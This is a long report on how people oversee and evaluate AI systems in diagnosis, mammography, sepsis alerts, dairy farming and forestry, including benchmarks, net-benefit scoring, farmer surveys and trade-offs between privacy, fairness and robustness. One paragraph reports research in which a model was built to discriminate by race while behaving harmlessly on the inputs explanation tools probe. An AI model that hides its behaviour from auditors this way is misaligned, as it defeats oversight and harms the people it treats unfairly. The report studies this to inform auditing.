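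*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* uses 304 hard diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or AI starts with a short summary and must ask for any further information. A separate language model, called the gatekeeper, has the case file and reveals a finding only when asked. Each visit and test adds to an estimated bill. The MAI-DxO system has a language model act as a panel of physicians who propose diagnoses and choose the next question or test.

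Much of MAI-DxO's diagnostic ability seems to come from the underlying model. In the 2025 version of *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, OpenAI's o3 alone diagnosed 78.6% of cases correctly at an average cost of $7,850. MAI-DxO reached 79.9% for $2,397, or 85.5% for $7,184, so at that stage the panel did more to cut costs than to raise accuracy.

The test is more realistic than a multiple-choice exam because choosing what to ask is a large part of diagnosis. But the gatekeeper answers from a complete file, whereas a real patient may forget a symptom or be too ill to speak. The journal also chooses unusual cases. A system that favours rare diagnoses would do well on them but might order needless tests for ordinary patients. The emergency cases partly address this concern. The doctors also worked alone, without the specialists they would normally consult about such difficult cases.

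The study's main limit as evidence on supervision is that the doctors and the AI solved the cases separately, so it does not measure how often a doctor would have caught the AI's errors or rejected its correct answers. The figures do suggest that supervision would be hard. If the two made their errors independently, only the AI would be right in 53% of the hard cases and only the doctor in 6%. When only one of them was right, it would be the AI almost nine times out of ten on the hard cases and about four times out of five on the emergency cases. A doctor who overruled the AI whenever she disagreed would do much more harm than good, so she would need some way to recognise the few disagreements in which she was right.

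Another study in *Science*, from April 2026, used real hospital records and again had doctors and AI work separately. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency cases, against 55% for physicians. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI Outperformed Doctors at Diagnosing Real-World ER Patients in a New Study* identifies the model as a preview version of o1, from 2024, and notes that it worked only from written documentation. There were 76 cases, so the gap is about nine patients.

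Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients will talk to MAI-DxO. Researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments. The study will test the system on patients who forget things, but it won't show what happens when a doctor has to decide whether to accept its diagnosis.

### Where clinicians with AI improved results

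The best evidence that supervised AI can help patients comes from breast screening in Sweden. Two radiologists there normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to this procedure or to one with AI. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for risk. Two radiologists read those with the highest score, one read the rest, and all of them could see the AI's marks.

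Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading, and the radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do. False alarms hardly rose, from 1.4% to 1.5% of women. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. Results published in 2026 also covered cancers that appeared between screening rounds, either because screening had missed them or because they grew quickly. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, so the lighter workload did not lead to more missed cancers.

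This is consistent with the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. The suggestions in that experiment were deliberately wrong 30% of the time, while the Swedish system was accurate enough that radiologists who relied on it were rarely misled. The Swedish trial also used AI to direct attention, by assigning a second reader to the images most likely to show cancer.

Sepsis alerts have helped too, though the evidence is weaker. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) compared 6,217 septic patients treated before and after two San Diego emergency departments introduced an alert called COMPOSER. The share of patients who died in hospital fell by 1.9 percentage points, and staff gave more patients the full recommended treatment. Other changes in care during the same period could have contributed. Nurses received the alerts and decided whether to act on them. They could see the patient, so they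 had information the software lacked.

### Designs for oversight

Asking people to record their own answer before they see the AI's is meant to keep their judgement independent. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays of animals. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, so the method reduced their reliance on the AI without making them better at judging when to rely on it. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), a trial with 70 clinicians, the order made little difference. Accuracy was 82% when the clinicians went first and 85% when the AI did, compared with 75% for clinicians using conventional sources. In both versions, the AI then wrote a summary of where the two opinions agreed and differed, which may have helped more than the order did.

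Some studies of this design cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effect of seeing a case twice. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, for instance, 42 doctors diagnosed 40 cases alone and then reassessed them the same day with a model's suggestions. The doctors might have changed some diagnoses on a second reading even without the suggestions.

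**Showing uncertainty.** A model can show how confident it is in each prediction so that people know when to be careful. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) found that this helped people trust a model more when it was likely to be right, but did not make their final decisions more accurate. A low confidence score helps only if the person can judge the case better than the model, and the participants often found the same cases difficult as the model did. Confidence scores also don't help people catch errors that the model makes with high confidence.

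**Reviewing selected cases.** People can concentrate on the cases where they are most likely to help. Suppose the tree-stress model misclassifies 500 of 5,000 crowns, and half of these errors are among the 500 crowns with the lowest confidence scores. A forester who visits those 500 could correct 250 errors, while 500 random visits would turn up about 50. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to past UK mammograms with CoDoC, a program that learns when to accept an AI's answer and when to pass the case to a doctor. It cut false alarms by 25% without missing more cancers. The MASAI trial is stronger evidence for the general approach because it tested a similar division of work on new patients. Someone still has to check a random sample of the remaining cases.

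**Practising without AI.** Airline pilots face the same problem with autopilots, and in 2013 the US aviation regulator advised airlines to have them fly by hand more often. A colonoscopy centre could switch its software off for one examination in ten, which would also show whether its doctors' unaided detection rate was falling. But if the software raises detection from 36% to 44%, switching it off this often would mean missing adenomas in about eight more patients per 1,000 colonoscopies. Practising on recorded videos would avoid this, though it may not preserve the skill of steering the camera. Trials have not yet established how much practice is enough.

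For a task like mammogram reading, where accurate AI already exists and errors can have serious consequences, selective review has the best support. The other three are easy enough to add, but none has comparable evidence from patients.

### The evidence from farms and forests

Trials like these with farmers or foresters are very hard to find. The veterinary X-ray experiment comes closest to farming, but its participants were specialists looking at images, so it does not show whether a dairy farmer who receives a daily list of cows stops noticing sick ones that are not on it. That is plausible, because a farmer with a milking robot handles each cow less often and has fewer chances to notice a hard or swollen udder.

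The forestry figures mostly concern speed. In a test cited by Holzinger and colleagues, a crane control that lets the operator steer only the tip shortened loading by 5.2% and unloading by 7.9%. Such controls also make the machines easier to learn, which matters because learning to operate a harvester takes about nine months on average. An operator who has only ever used the assisted mode might struggle when it fails, but the studies did not test this. Holzinger and colleagues warn that more information in the cab can divide operators' attention and lead to errors. In 2022, they wrote that most of this research had not reached real forests.

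Supervision is also difficult in forestry because experts often disagree about the right answer. Holzinger and colleagues' 2024 review cites studies in which foresters, loggers and students chose trees to fell and agreed in about 70% of cases. When a forester overrules an algorithm's choice of tree, the algorithm may have made a mistake, or another forester might have made the same choice. Simulations suggest that such differences have little effect on the size and volume of the trees after 50 years, though they may have a large immediate effect on timber income and the look of the forest.

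Holzinger and colleagues therefore suggest that owners, loggers and others agree on the selection rules in advance, and that an algorithm then apply them. People would check the rules instead of each marked tree. This would save time and let an owner object before anyone fells a tree. But a rule that suits most of the forest can be wrong for one part, such as a slope where the marked trees hold the soil in place, so a forester would still have to walk the stand before the harvester arrives.

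## What practitioners require and what machine-learning researchers measure

A forester with two days to walk a large forest wants to know where to go first. The researchers who developed her tree-stress model can tell her that it classifies 90% of tree crowns correctly. That figure helps other researchers compare methods, but it doesn't show where the sick trees are or whether the model's map will save her any walking.

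| | Practitioner | Machine-learning researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Should I do anything differently for this cow, patient or stand? | Does this method predict better than earlier ones? |
| Unit of success | A sick cow treated in time, an hour saved | An average score over a test set, such as AUC or F1 |
| Data | One farm or ward, with broken sensors and missing readings | A fixed collection that many teams share, often cleaned |
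| Cost of error | Depends on the error and on who pays for it | Usually the same for every error of one kind |
| Time horizon | A shift, a season, or decades in a forest | The time it takes to run a test and publish it |
| Explanation | A reason to act that she can check and repeat to others | An account of which inputs influenced the output |

The columns describe roles more than people. Many machine-learning researchers work in hospitals, and many of Holzinger's co-authors are agricultural or forest engineers.

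Of the rows in the table, the cost of error probably matters most in practice. Many plant-disease studies report F1, which equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true alarms, false alarms and missed cases. F1 gives missed cases and false alarms equal weight. But a missed case is much worse for a tomato grower who can pull out a suspect plant for a few cents but may lose the whole greenhouse if a disease spreads.

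### Why researchers rely on benchmarks

Researchers have good reason to work this way, because when every team tests on the same data, a better score is evidence of a better method rather than of easier photographs. In the contest based on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled images, the winning program's error rate fell from about 28% in 2010 to under 4% in 2015. The largest drop came in 2012 from a neural network, and because every team had taken the same test, the others could see at once that the approach was worth copying. The network that Mohanty and colleagues trained on leaf photographs used a design that had won the ImageNet contest.

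Benchmarks also take less time and effort than field trials. No team could have arranged the *AgriPath* comparison, with its 65 combinations of crop and disease, on working farms in one season. Benchmarks also make it easier to separate a model's effect from other causes. If fewer patients die of sepsis after a hospital installs an alert, the cause could be the alert, a new head nurse or a mild winter. But when two models are tested on the same records, a difference in their results comes from the models.

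A benchmark score is a sensible tool for choosing between methods, but it is not enough evidence for a hospital or a farmer to buy a product.

### Net benefit

One measure builds the practitioner's costs into the score. Vickers and Elkin proposed it in *Decision Curve Analysis* (2006) and called it net benefit:

NB = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

Here n is the number of cases and p is the lowest risk at which the practitioner would act. A dairy farmer who would examine a cow with a 10% risk of mastitis, but not one with a lower risk, has p = 10%. Among ten cows at that risk, on average one is sick and nine are healthy, so to her, finding one sick cow is just worth nine needless examinations. The harm of a false alarm is therefore 1/9 of the benefit of a true alarm, which equals p/(1 − p).

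The table compares two mastitis models in 1,000 cows, of which 100 are sick, and adds a program that never raises an alarm.

| | Model A | Model B | No alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 80 | 60 | 0 |
| False alarms | 180 | 90 | 0 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 31% | 40% | None raised |
| Accuracy | 80% | 87% | 90% |
| F1 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Net benefit at p = 10% | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0 |

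Model A scores 0.08 − 0.18/9 = 0.06, and Model B scores 0.06 − 0.09/9 = 0.05. This farmer is therefore better off with Model A, even though Model B has higher accuracy and F1 and is right more often when it raises an alarm. The difference of 0.01 is worth as much to her as finding ten more sick cows per 1,000 without any extra false alarms. Examining every cow would score 0.1 − 0.9/9 = 0, the same as examining none.

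A farmer with less time might examine a cow only when its risk reaches 25%. If the two lists of alarms stayed the same, Model A would score 0.02 and Model B 0.03, so she should choose B. The models score the same when p is about 18%. Which model is better for a farm depends on what the farmer's time is worth, so data on cows alone cannot settle the question.

By the same formula, alarms do more good than harm only if the share that are right is higher than p. At Wong and colleagues' Michigan site, about 13% of the encounters flagged by the sepsis alert involved sepsis, so by this measure the alert was worth having only for staff who would act at a risk below 13%.

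Net benefit counts every false alarm as equally harmful, although the fortieth in a shift may do more harm than the first because the nurse has stopped reading the alarms. It also leaves out the price of the system and the work of running it.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020), a field study, mainly found that using such a system involves work that no score measures. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. In Thailand, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to specialists, who could take ten weeks to reply. Google had a model that could assess a photograph within minutes, and its sensitivity and specificity had been above 90% in earlier tests. The researchers watched nurses use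 it in 11 clinics.

The model rejected photographs too poor to assess reliably, which is a reasonable safeguard, but only two of the clinics had a screening room that staff could darken to widen patients' pupils enough for a good picture. In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%. Under the study's rules, a patient with a rejected image had to see a specialist at a hospital, which could mean a long journey and a day without pay. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected images they could read themselves. Slow internet connections also held up the queue, and during one two-hour outage a clinic screened about half as many patients as planned.

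The model was still accurate in a later study of 7,651 patients in the Thai screening programme. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) found that its sensitivity was 91%, compared with 85% for the specialists who checked images, and that its specificity was almost the same as theirs. The researchers had measured accuracy correctly, but they had not measured the darkness of the rooms, the speed of the connection or the cost of a referral, which determined what the system was like to use.

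### What clinicians ask for

Interviews from 2019, before language models reached hospitals, showed that clinicians and researchers meant different things by "explanation". In *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians from intensive care and emergency departments. The clinicians saw explanations largely as a way to justify decisions to patients and colleagues. They wanted to see which facts about the patient lay behind a prediction, and they could accept a model that was sometimes wrong if they knew when to expect errors.

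The 21 pathologists whom Cai, Winter and colleagues interviewed for *"Hello AI"* (2019) wanted to know which cases the AI assistant was good at, whether it was strict or lenient in borderline cases, and what its makers had designed it to do. A heat map of a single slide provides none of this information, but a page of test results broken down by type of case would provide most of it.

Clinicians who had used a system for some time seemed less concerned with how it worked. For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 users of the sepsis system whose promptly confirmed alerts were associated with a lower death rate. These clinicians could come to trust the system through their own experience, validation, and expert endorsement, without a deep understanding of machine learning. The sample is limited because people who gave up on a system rarely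 take part in interviews about using it.

*Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) examined why clinicians at one hospital had abandoned the sepsis prediction tool in their records software. It concluded that the tool gave a final judgement when clinicians needed help with the steps before it, such as deciding what to suspect and which test to order. The researchers built a prototype that suggests the laboratory tests most likely to reduce the uncertainty in its prediction. Six clinicians reviewed it favourably, though no patient's care depended on it.

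More recent work has widened the list of requirements. Tun and colleagues' 2025 review of 27 studies, *Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers*, found that transparency mattered, but so did training, ease of use, validation and control over the system. In a survey of more than 1,000 US doctors that the American Medical Association published the same year, 88% wanted a channel for reporting problems, 87% wanted assurances about data privacy and 84% wanted the AI to work inside their records software. Benchmarks don't measure any of these three things. The association represents doctors, so it has an interest in who is blamed when AI goes wrong.

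### Four explanations of the same cow

The clearest direct comparison of users with the people who build for them comes from German dairy farming. Girmay and Möhrle (2025), in *Perspectives on Explanation Formats From Two Stakeholder Groups in Germany*, invented a herd management system that assesses the risk of mastitis and designed four ways for it to explain an assessment:

- a short text in ordinary language
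- a set of rules that check whether each of the cow's readings is in the healthy range
- a comparison with other cows in the herd
- a time series of the cow's own recent readings

Fourteen farmers rated how easy each format was to understand and how much they would trust a system that used it. Thirteen employees of software companies then answered the same questions as they thought farmers would. The table gives the median ratings on a scale from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

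| Format | Easy to understand: farmers | Easy to understand: providers' guess | Trust: farmers | Trust: providers' guess | Providers' votes for best format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 4.5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Rules | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Herd comparison | 4 | 4 | 3.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Time series | 4.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 4 | 3 |

The providers favoured rules. Farmers most often preferred the time series, followed by rules, but there was no clear favourite and every format had some support. Several farmers wanted to switch between formats depending on the situation, and one provider suggested the same.

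Two of the providers said that rules are easy to understand and also the easiest format to implement, which is an advantage for the developer. Others assumed that busy farmers want as little information as possible, but one farmer complained that the text left out too much. Girmay and Möhrle suggest that people who write software tend to think in rules, and so find them natural.

The farmers liked the time series best but gave it the lowest score for trust, and the study could not establish why. Perhaps they value the chart because it lets them judge the cow for themselves, even if they don't place much trust in the system that draws it, in which case the low score is not a defect.

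The two groups had only 14 and 13 people, so a few different answers could have changed these medians. Both groups were also answering about a hypothetical system. The study is good evidence that developers can guess wrong, but weak evidence about which format farmers in general prefer.

A larger survey suggests that there may be no such general preference. Girmay, Droste and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability Needs in Agriculture*, showed 40 German dairy farmers explanations at five levels of detail, for decisions about feeding, breeding and health. The farmers also chose how much they wanted to know about the handling of their data. A clustering program sorted the answers into five groups:

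| Group | Farmers | Detail about recommendations | Detail about data privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carefree power-users | 5 | High | Low |
| Detail-oriented privacy-sceptics | 10 | High | High |
| Minimalists | 7 | Low | Low |
| Pragmatists | 8 | Enough to act on | Basic |
| Selective privacy-sceptics | 10 | Only where they lack experience | High |

No single explanation screen would therefore suit everyone. Members of the last group want different things for different decisions. A farmer who has fed cows for 20 years may not want software to explain feeding to him, but may welcome an explanation of a breeding recommendation.

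Older farmers tended to want less technical detail about feeding and more detail about the privacy of breeding data. Girmay and colleagues compared nearly 50 pairs of characteristics and preferences, and two or three would look significant by chance alone, so patterns like these may be coincidences.

### What foresters want

Foresters have had less attention. Researchers at Northern Arizona University (NAU) interviewed 20 forestry professionals in the US Southwest, from government, industry and universities. According to NAU's *How could AI help (and hurt) forestry?*, none of them wanted AI to replace human expertise or to make critical decisions without oversight. They worried about who would be accountable for a decision nobody could explain. They also feared that developers would train models on poor data from some public agencies, and that managers would trust the results when deciding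 where to cut trees or burn.

They were keener on help with routine work. Many were overworked because of staff shortages, and they would gladly hand over paperwork, summaries and lesson planning. They also saw promise in AI for analysing laser surveys, as long as an experienced person made the final judgement.

The published study, *Knowledge, attitudes, and practices of forestry professionals towards artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), describes a complex relationship between AI and cuts to the workforce. This complicates the wish for relief, because a tool that takes over the paperwork of an understaffed office can ease its burden but can also give a manager a reason not to fill the vacancies. A sample of twenty people from one dry region can show what concerns exist, but not how common they are among foresters elsewhere, such as those at a Finnish company that already relies on computerised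 harvesters.

### Trust and the digital divide on farms

The review of 38 farm studies by Bhattarai and colleagues found that data governance was the most common concern. Twenty-five studies reported low trust in AI among farmers. Only ten named a lack of explainability as a barrier, the same number that named unreliability or high cost. Explainability has prompted much technical research, but it is one of several concerns in these studies.

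The count of 25 does not mean that two-thirds of farmers distrust AI. The reviewers searched for papers with words such as "trust" and "ethical", and excluded those that described applications without discussing the challenges, so studies of contented users were unlikely to be included. In addition, one person classified all the papers, and the studies did not assess trust in a standard way.

Bhattarai and colleagues distinguish trust in a system's performance from trust in what its owner does with the data. Trust in performance can come first. Some smallholders in Thailand and farmers in India adopted AI tools because they could see a benefit, such as better yields, easier credit or lower water use, even though they still had doubts about data. Wide use therefore does not show that farmers have accepted the terms for using their data.

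Twenty-five of the studies described a large digital divide, and none described a small one. The divide is the gap between the connections, devices and skills that a system requires and those that farmers have. It tends to widen because models fit large farms best, so those farms gain most from buying more sensors, which produce more data for the next models. A small farm also has fewer hectares to spread the cost of a subscription across. Many Polish smallholders over 50 did not feel confident using digital tools at all.

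A farmer whose connection drops whenever she opens the dashboard needs a system that works offline and someone to call; better explanations would not help her. Farmers in these studies generally trusted advisers and other farmers more than software, partly because a person can answer a follow-up question.

### Why surveys put farmers' use of AI anywhere from 14% to 75%

Most of the farmer surveys of 2026 were carried out by organisations with an interest in the results. Bushel (2026) sells software to farmers and grain buyers. McKinsey, the consultancy that produced *Global Farmer Insights* (2026), addresses its advice to companies that serve farmers. MorganMyers, a marketing firm for farm businesses, ran the survey reported in Valley News Today's *Survey shows farmers split on AI use in the fields* and in *Farmers Explore AI but Trust Takes Time* (Martin, 2026). Purdue University produced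 the fourth survey, *High Input-Cost Concerns Continue to Weigh on Farmer Sentiment* (2026), with CME Group, which runs exchanges for trading farm commodities.

| Survey | People asked | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bushel | More than 1,400 farmers in the US and Canada | Using AI tools on the farm today | 14% |
| McKinsey | 5,500 farmers worldwide | Using generative AI for farm tasks | 17% |
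| MorganMyers | 166 farmers and ranchers | Having used tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini | 75% |
| Purdue University | 400 US farmers | Seeing no meaningful benefit in AI or data-driven tools | 52% |

Most of the gap probably comes from differences in what the questions ask. Someone who once asked ChatGPT for a birthday message would count as having used such a tool, but not as using AI on the farm today. How often people use the tools also matters, but accounts of the MorganMyers survey differ on this. Valley News Today reports that 48% of all respondents used them at least weekly, while Martin says nearly half of users did, which would be about 36% of all respondents.

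Farmers may also disagree about what AI is. *Farmers Are Using AI* (2026), from AG Information Network of the West, reports a survey, apparently Bushel's, in which 11% of farmers were not sure whether they used AI. A dairy farmer who receives automatic mastitis warnings could honestly answer yes or no. Valley News Today cites a 2025 study by the farm supplier Syngenta, in which most farmers found AI "distant and alien" but could relate to the term "digital farming".

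Location explains a little more of the gap. *AI Use Grows Among Farmers, but Trust Remains Low* (Burnette, 2026) reports that 23% of North American farmers use generative AI, which is above McKinsey's worldwide average. Chance explains very little, because even a random sample of only 166 people would put the MorganMyers figure within about seven points of the truth. A bigger risk is that the sample was not random, since farmers who already use AI may be more willing to answer questions about it.

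The software seller reported the lowest figure, so commercial interests do not always push figures upwards. They are more likely to influence which questions a survey asks and what advice follows. MorganMyers, whose business is helping companies make their case to farmers, concludes that AI products will succeed if their makers support their claims with real-world results.

The surveys agree more closely that trust is low. Only 24% of the farmers in the MorganMyers survey trusted AI recommendations for their business fully or somewhat, and 45% were uncomfortable with letting AI influence real decisions. In McKinsey's survey, 6% named AI tools or AI search as a trusted source for decisions, while 56% named agronomists as a top influence on their purchases. Farmers can still use a tool they do not trust if they choose tasks where mistakes are easy to catch. They can check a draft letter in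 a minute, but a bad planting plan may not show until harvest. Among the larger farms in Bushel's survey that use AI, half use it for business or financial analysis and only a quarter for predicting yields or for agronomy.

In the MorganMyers survey, 62% of farmers said real-world farm results would raise their trust in AI, 30% chose the ability to override it, and 27% chose transparent data sources. The farmers who chose real-world results were in effect asking for external validation.

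### What patients and the public want

Patients bear the consequences of medical AI but rarely choose it. In a Pew Research Center survey of 11,004 US adults, published in 2023, 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their own doctor relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment. Yet 65% would want AI used in their own skin cancer screening, and more people expected AI to reduce medical mistakes (40%) than to increase them (27%). The main fear, shared by 57%, was that AI would worsen the relationship between patients and doctors. Pew asked these questions in December 2022, when most people had never used a chatbot, so the answers may be different now.

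Trust in AI also seems to depend on trust in the institution that uses it. *Patients' Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence* (Nong and Platt, 2025) surveyed about 2,000 US adults and found that 66% had low trust in their health system to use AI responsibly. People who trusted their health system in general were more likely to trust it with AI, while knowing more about AI made no clear difference. A hospital that has lost its patients' trust will probably not regain it by giving them information about algorithms.

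The public's view of explanations depends on how researchers ask. When Ploug and colleagues (2021) had about 1,000 Danes choose between imaginary hospital systems, respondents cared most that a doctor remained responsible for the decision, and next most about explainability. Van der Veer and colleagues (2021) assembled two English citizens' juries, which heard from experts over several days and then had to choose between accuracy and explanations. The jurors generally preferred accuracy for stroke care and kidney transplants, but thought explanations at least as important for hiring and criminal justice. People want both accuracy and explanations when they can have both, but many give up the explanation when keeping it might harm their health.

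Comparable studies of AI on farms and in forests are hard to find. The public also has a stake in how AI is used there, since a hiker cannot choose whether a nearby harvester has a driver.

### When people's wishes and their interests differ

Asking practitioners what they want can reveal practical problems such as a dark room or a slow connection, but it is less useful for finding out which design leads to better decisions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed this in *To Trust or to Think*, an experiment in which 199 people used an AI's advice to make meals healthier. Some saw the advice with an explanation. Others had to do something before seeing the advice, such as make their own choice or wait. Those who had to think first followed wrong advice less often, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this error most.

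Something similar may be true of doctors. They ask for explanations, but in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, heat maps did not reliably protect clinicians from a biased model. Foresters insist that a person should make the final decision, but pooled experiments suggest that this can lower accuracy when the AI is better than the person. The foresters may still be right, because someone has to be accountable for a felled tree, but they should know that they might lose some accuracy.

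The wish for fewer false alarms is another difficult case. In the net benefit example, the model with twice as many false alarms was better by the farmer's own standard. After a month of needless examinations, she might still prefer the model with fewer false alarms. If so, either she is underestimating the value of finding the extra sick cows, or her p was never really 10%. Showing her how many sick cows each model missed would help her decide which is true.

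Developers could test such questions on farms at little cost. They could try each of the four mastitis explanations for a month on a few dozen farms and have a vet examine a random sample of cows to count the cases that farmers missed. Farmers could still choose the format they liked, but they would know how many sick cows they were likely to miss with it.

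## Assessing the five properties together

A farmer or a nurse uses a system as a whole, but researchers usually test its properties one at a time. Separate tests can mislead because a change that improves one property may damage another that nobody tests again. *HIV-PrivFed*, a study of a model that predicts HIV risk, describes such a fault. Thirteen data holders trained the model together, using a penalty to keep their versions from drifting apart. Opacus, a widely used privacy program, silently discards this penalty if developers apply it before the step that adds privacy noise. The model would still pass a privacy test because the noise remains.

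In *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, Cresswell (2025) goes through every pair of five properties (fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and the ability to state uncertainty) and describes how improving one can harm the other. He deliberately looked for conflicts, so his list shows that they are possible but not how often they occur.

### Privacy and small groups

Differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect a model, can reduce accuracy most for small groups. One reason is that training caps each record's contribution. If the cap is 1, a typical patient's record that would contribute 0.5 is unaffected, while an unusual patient's record that would contribute 4 loses three-quarters of its influence. Records of patients from small groups exceed the cap more often because the model has had few similar cases to learn from.

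The added noise also matters more in a small group. At an ε of 0.1, a published count is typically off by ten patients, which is 0.1% of a group of 10,000 but 5% of a group of 200.

*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) showed that differential privacy can reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others, and that accuracy tended to fall most where it was already low. In an experiment in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020), accuracy fell by 7 percentage points for well-represented classes and by 68 points for an underrepresented one. But on two sets of census records, the minority group did not always lose more accuracy than the majority.

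Other results are more encouraging. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023), which included medical images, found that private training left the gaps between groups about the same on average, whatever the size of the group. In *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026), a neural network trained without protection was 84.1% accurate, and its rate of positive predictions differed by 13 percentage points between groups. A network trained for both privacy (at an ε of 0.1) and fairness was 83.0% accurate, with a gap of 5 points. A logistic regression lost more accuracy under the same requirements, falling from 83.8% to 74.9%.

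*SoK* (2023), a review of fairness, interpretability and privacy, reports that a privacy method called PATE harms small groups less than the usual method does at similar levels of privacy. PATE trains several models on separate parts of the data and adds noise to their votes.

These results are so mixed that a hospital has to measure the effect on its own patients. Few medical researchers have done so. Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed 74 studies of differential privacy and list only five that examined its effect on different groups.

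### Side effects of adversarial training

Adversarial training, which prepares a model for deliberately altered inputs, can make it less accurate on ordinary ones. Madry and colleagues (2018) measured this in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, using small photographs of animals and vehicles. A network with ordinary training correctly classified 95% of unaltered images but only 3.5% of images altered by a strong attack. Adversarial training raised accuracy on the altered images to 46% but lowered it on the unaltered ones to 87%. That loss would not be justified for a tree-stress model that nobody has a reason to attack.

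Adversarial training can also widen the differences in accuracy between classes, as it did in several studies that Cresswell cites. It can weaken privacy too, because it tends to increase the influence of individual records on the model. One team tested six defences against altered inputs, and all six made it easier for an attacker to find out whose records were in the training data. Differential privacy tends to make a model easier to fool, so a hospital that adds both protections has to test them again in combination.

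### Explanations that leak or mislead

Some explanations reveal training records directly. If the sepsis alert justified a warning by showing the three most similar past patients, it would disclose their records to anyone who read it. Attributions can leak information too. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2021) reports that gradient-based explanations can help an attacker tell whether a record was in the training set, because these explanations look different for cases the model predicts with high confidence.

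Developers can also manipulate explanations. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built a model that used race to make decisions about real people but behaved harmlessly on the unrealistic cases that attribution methods create. The explanations could then hide the discrimination by pointing to an irrelevant feature. An auditor who had only the explanations might have approved the model, but comparing its decisions for people of different races would have exposed the discrimination.

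Even honest explanations can be less reliable for some groups, as with the system that rated surgeons' skill. Cresswell points out that this difference can make a model unfair even if its predictions are fair.

### Missing identifiers and subgroup checks

Removing personal details from records protects patients but can hide that a model works less well for some of them. Tuttle and colleagues found that a sepsis model worked less well for patients over 69. If the hospital had deleted ages to prevent re-identification, the model would still have worked less well for these patients, but nobody could have measured the difference.

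*FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues, 2023), a guideline for medical AI that the *BMJ* published in 2025, recommends collecting details such as age, sex and ethnicity, with patients' consent and an ethics committee's approval. The committee is supposed to weigh the benefit of detecting discrimination against the risk of re-identifying patients. A hospital can reduce that risk by keeping broad age bands instead of birth dates and giving them only to the people who check for discrimination.

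Correcting an unfair model can create a further privacy problem, because training that gives more weight to a small group can also make the model memorise that group's records. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) treats the effect of fairness methods on leaks as an open question and adapts membership inference attacks to measure it for each group.

### Where properties support each other

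Some measures improve several properties at once. Reducing overfitting usually makes a model more accurate on new patients and less likely to reveal information about the patients in its training data. When heat maps show that a model relies on a shortcut, developers can use that information to make it more robust. Besides protecting privacy, differential privacy limits the damage an attacker can do by planting a false record, although this protection weakens quickly as the number of false records grows.

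A fact about one property can also resolve a concern about another. *Lessons Learned in Performing a Trustworthy AI and Fundamental Rights Assessment* (Boonstra, Bruneault and colleagues, 2024) examines a system that maps grass on Dutch heathland from satellite images. Some assessors were concerned about privacy until the technical experts established that each pixel covered at least 10 metres, which is too coarse to show a person.

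*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) argues that some conflicts are unavoidable, but that developers can reduce others by choosing more carefully which changes in the data a model should ignore. For example, the tree-stress model should ignore changes in shadow but not in leaf colour.

### Six ways to assess a whole system

Several organisations have developed methods for assessing a system as a whole. None of them replaces the conformity assessment that the law requires for some products.

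| Method | Who assesses | Evidence | Can the result stop a deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTAI | The organisation that builds or uses the system | Its own answers to a questionnaire | Only if the organisation chooses |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | The organisation, ideally with outside reviewers | Its own tests, records and users' feedback | Only if the organisation chooses |
| Z-Inspection | Outside experts, together with the system's owner | Documents, claims the owner can prove, published research | No, it gives advice |
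| FUTURE-AI | Developers and hospitals | Tests on outside data, user studies, monitoring | No, unless a buyer insists |
| Assurance case | The developer writes it and a reviewer challenges it | An argument in which test results support each claim | Yes, where a regulator or buyer must accept it |
| THEMIS tools | Users, with the help of software | Measurements of the model, a map of risks, users' priorities | No |

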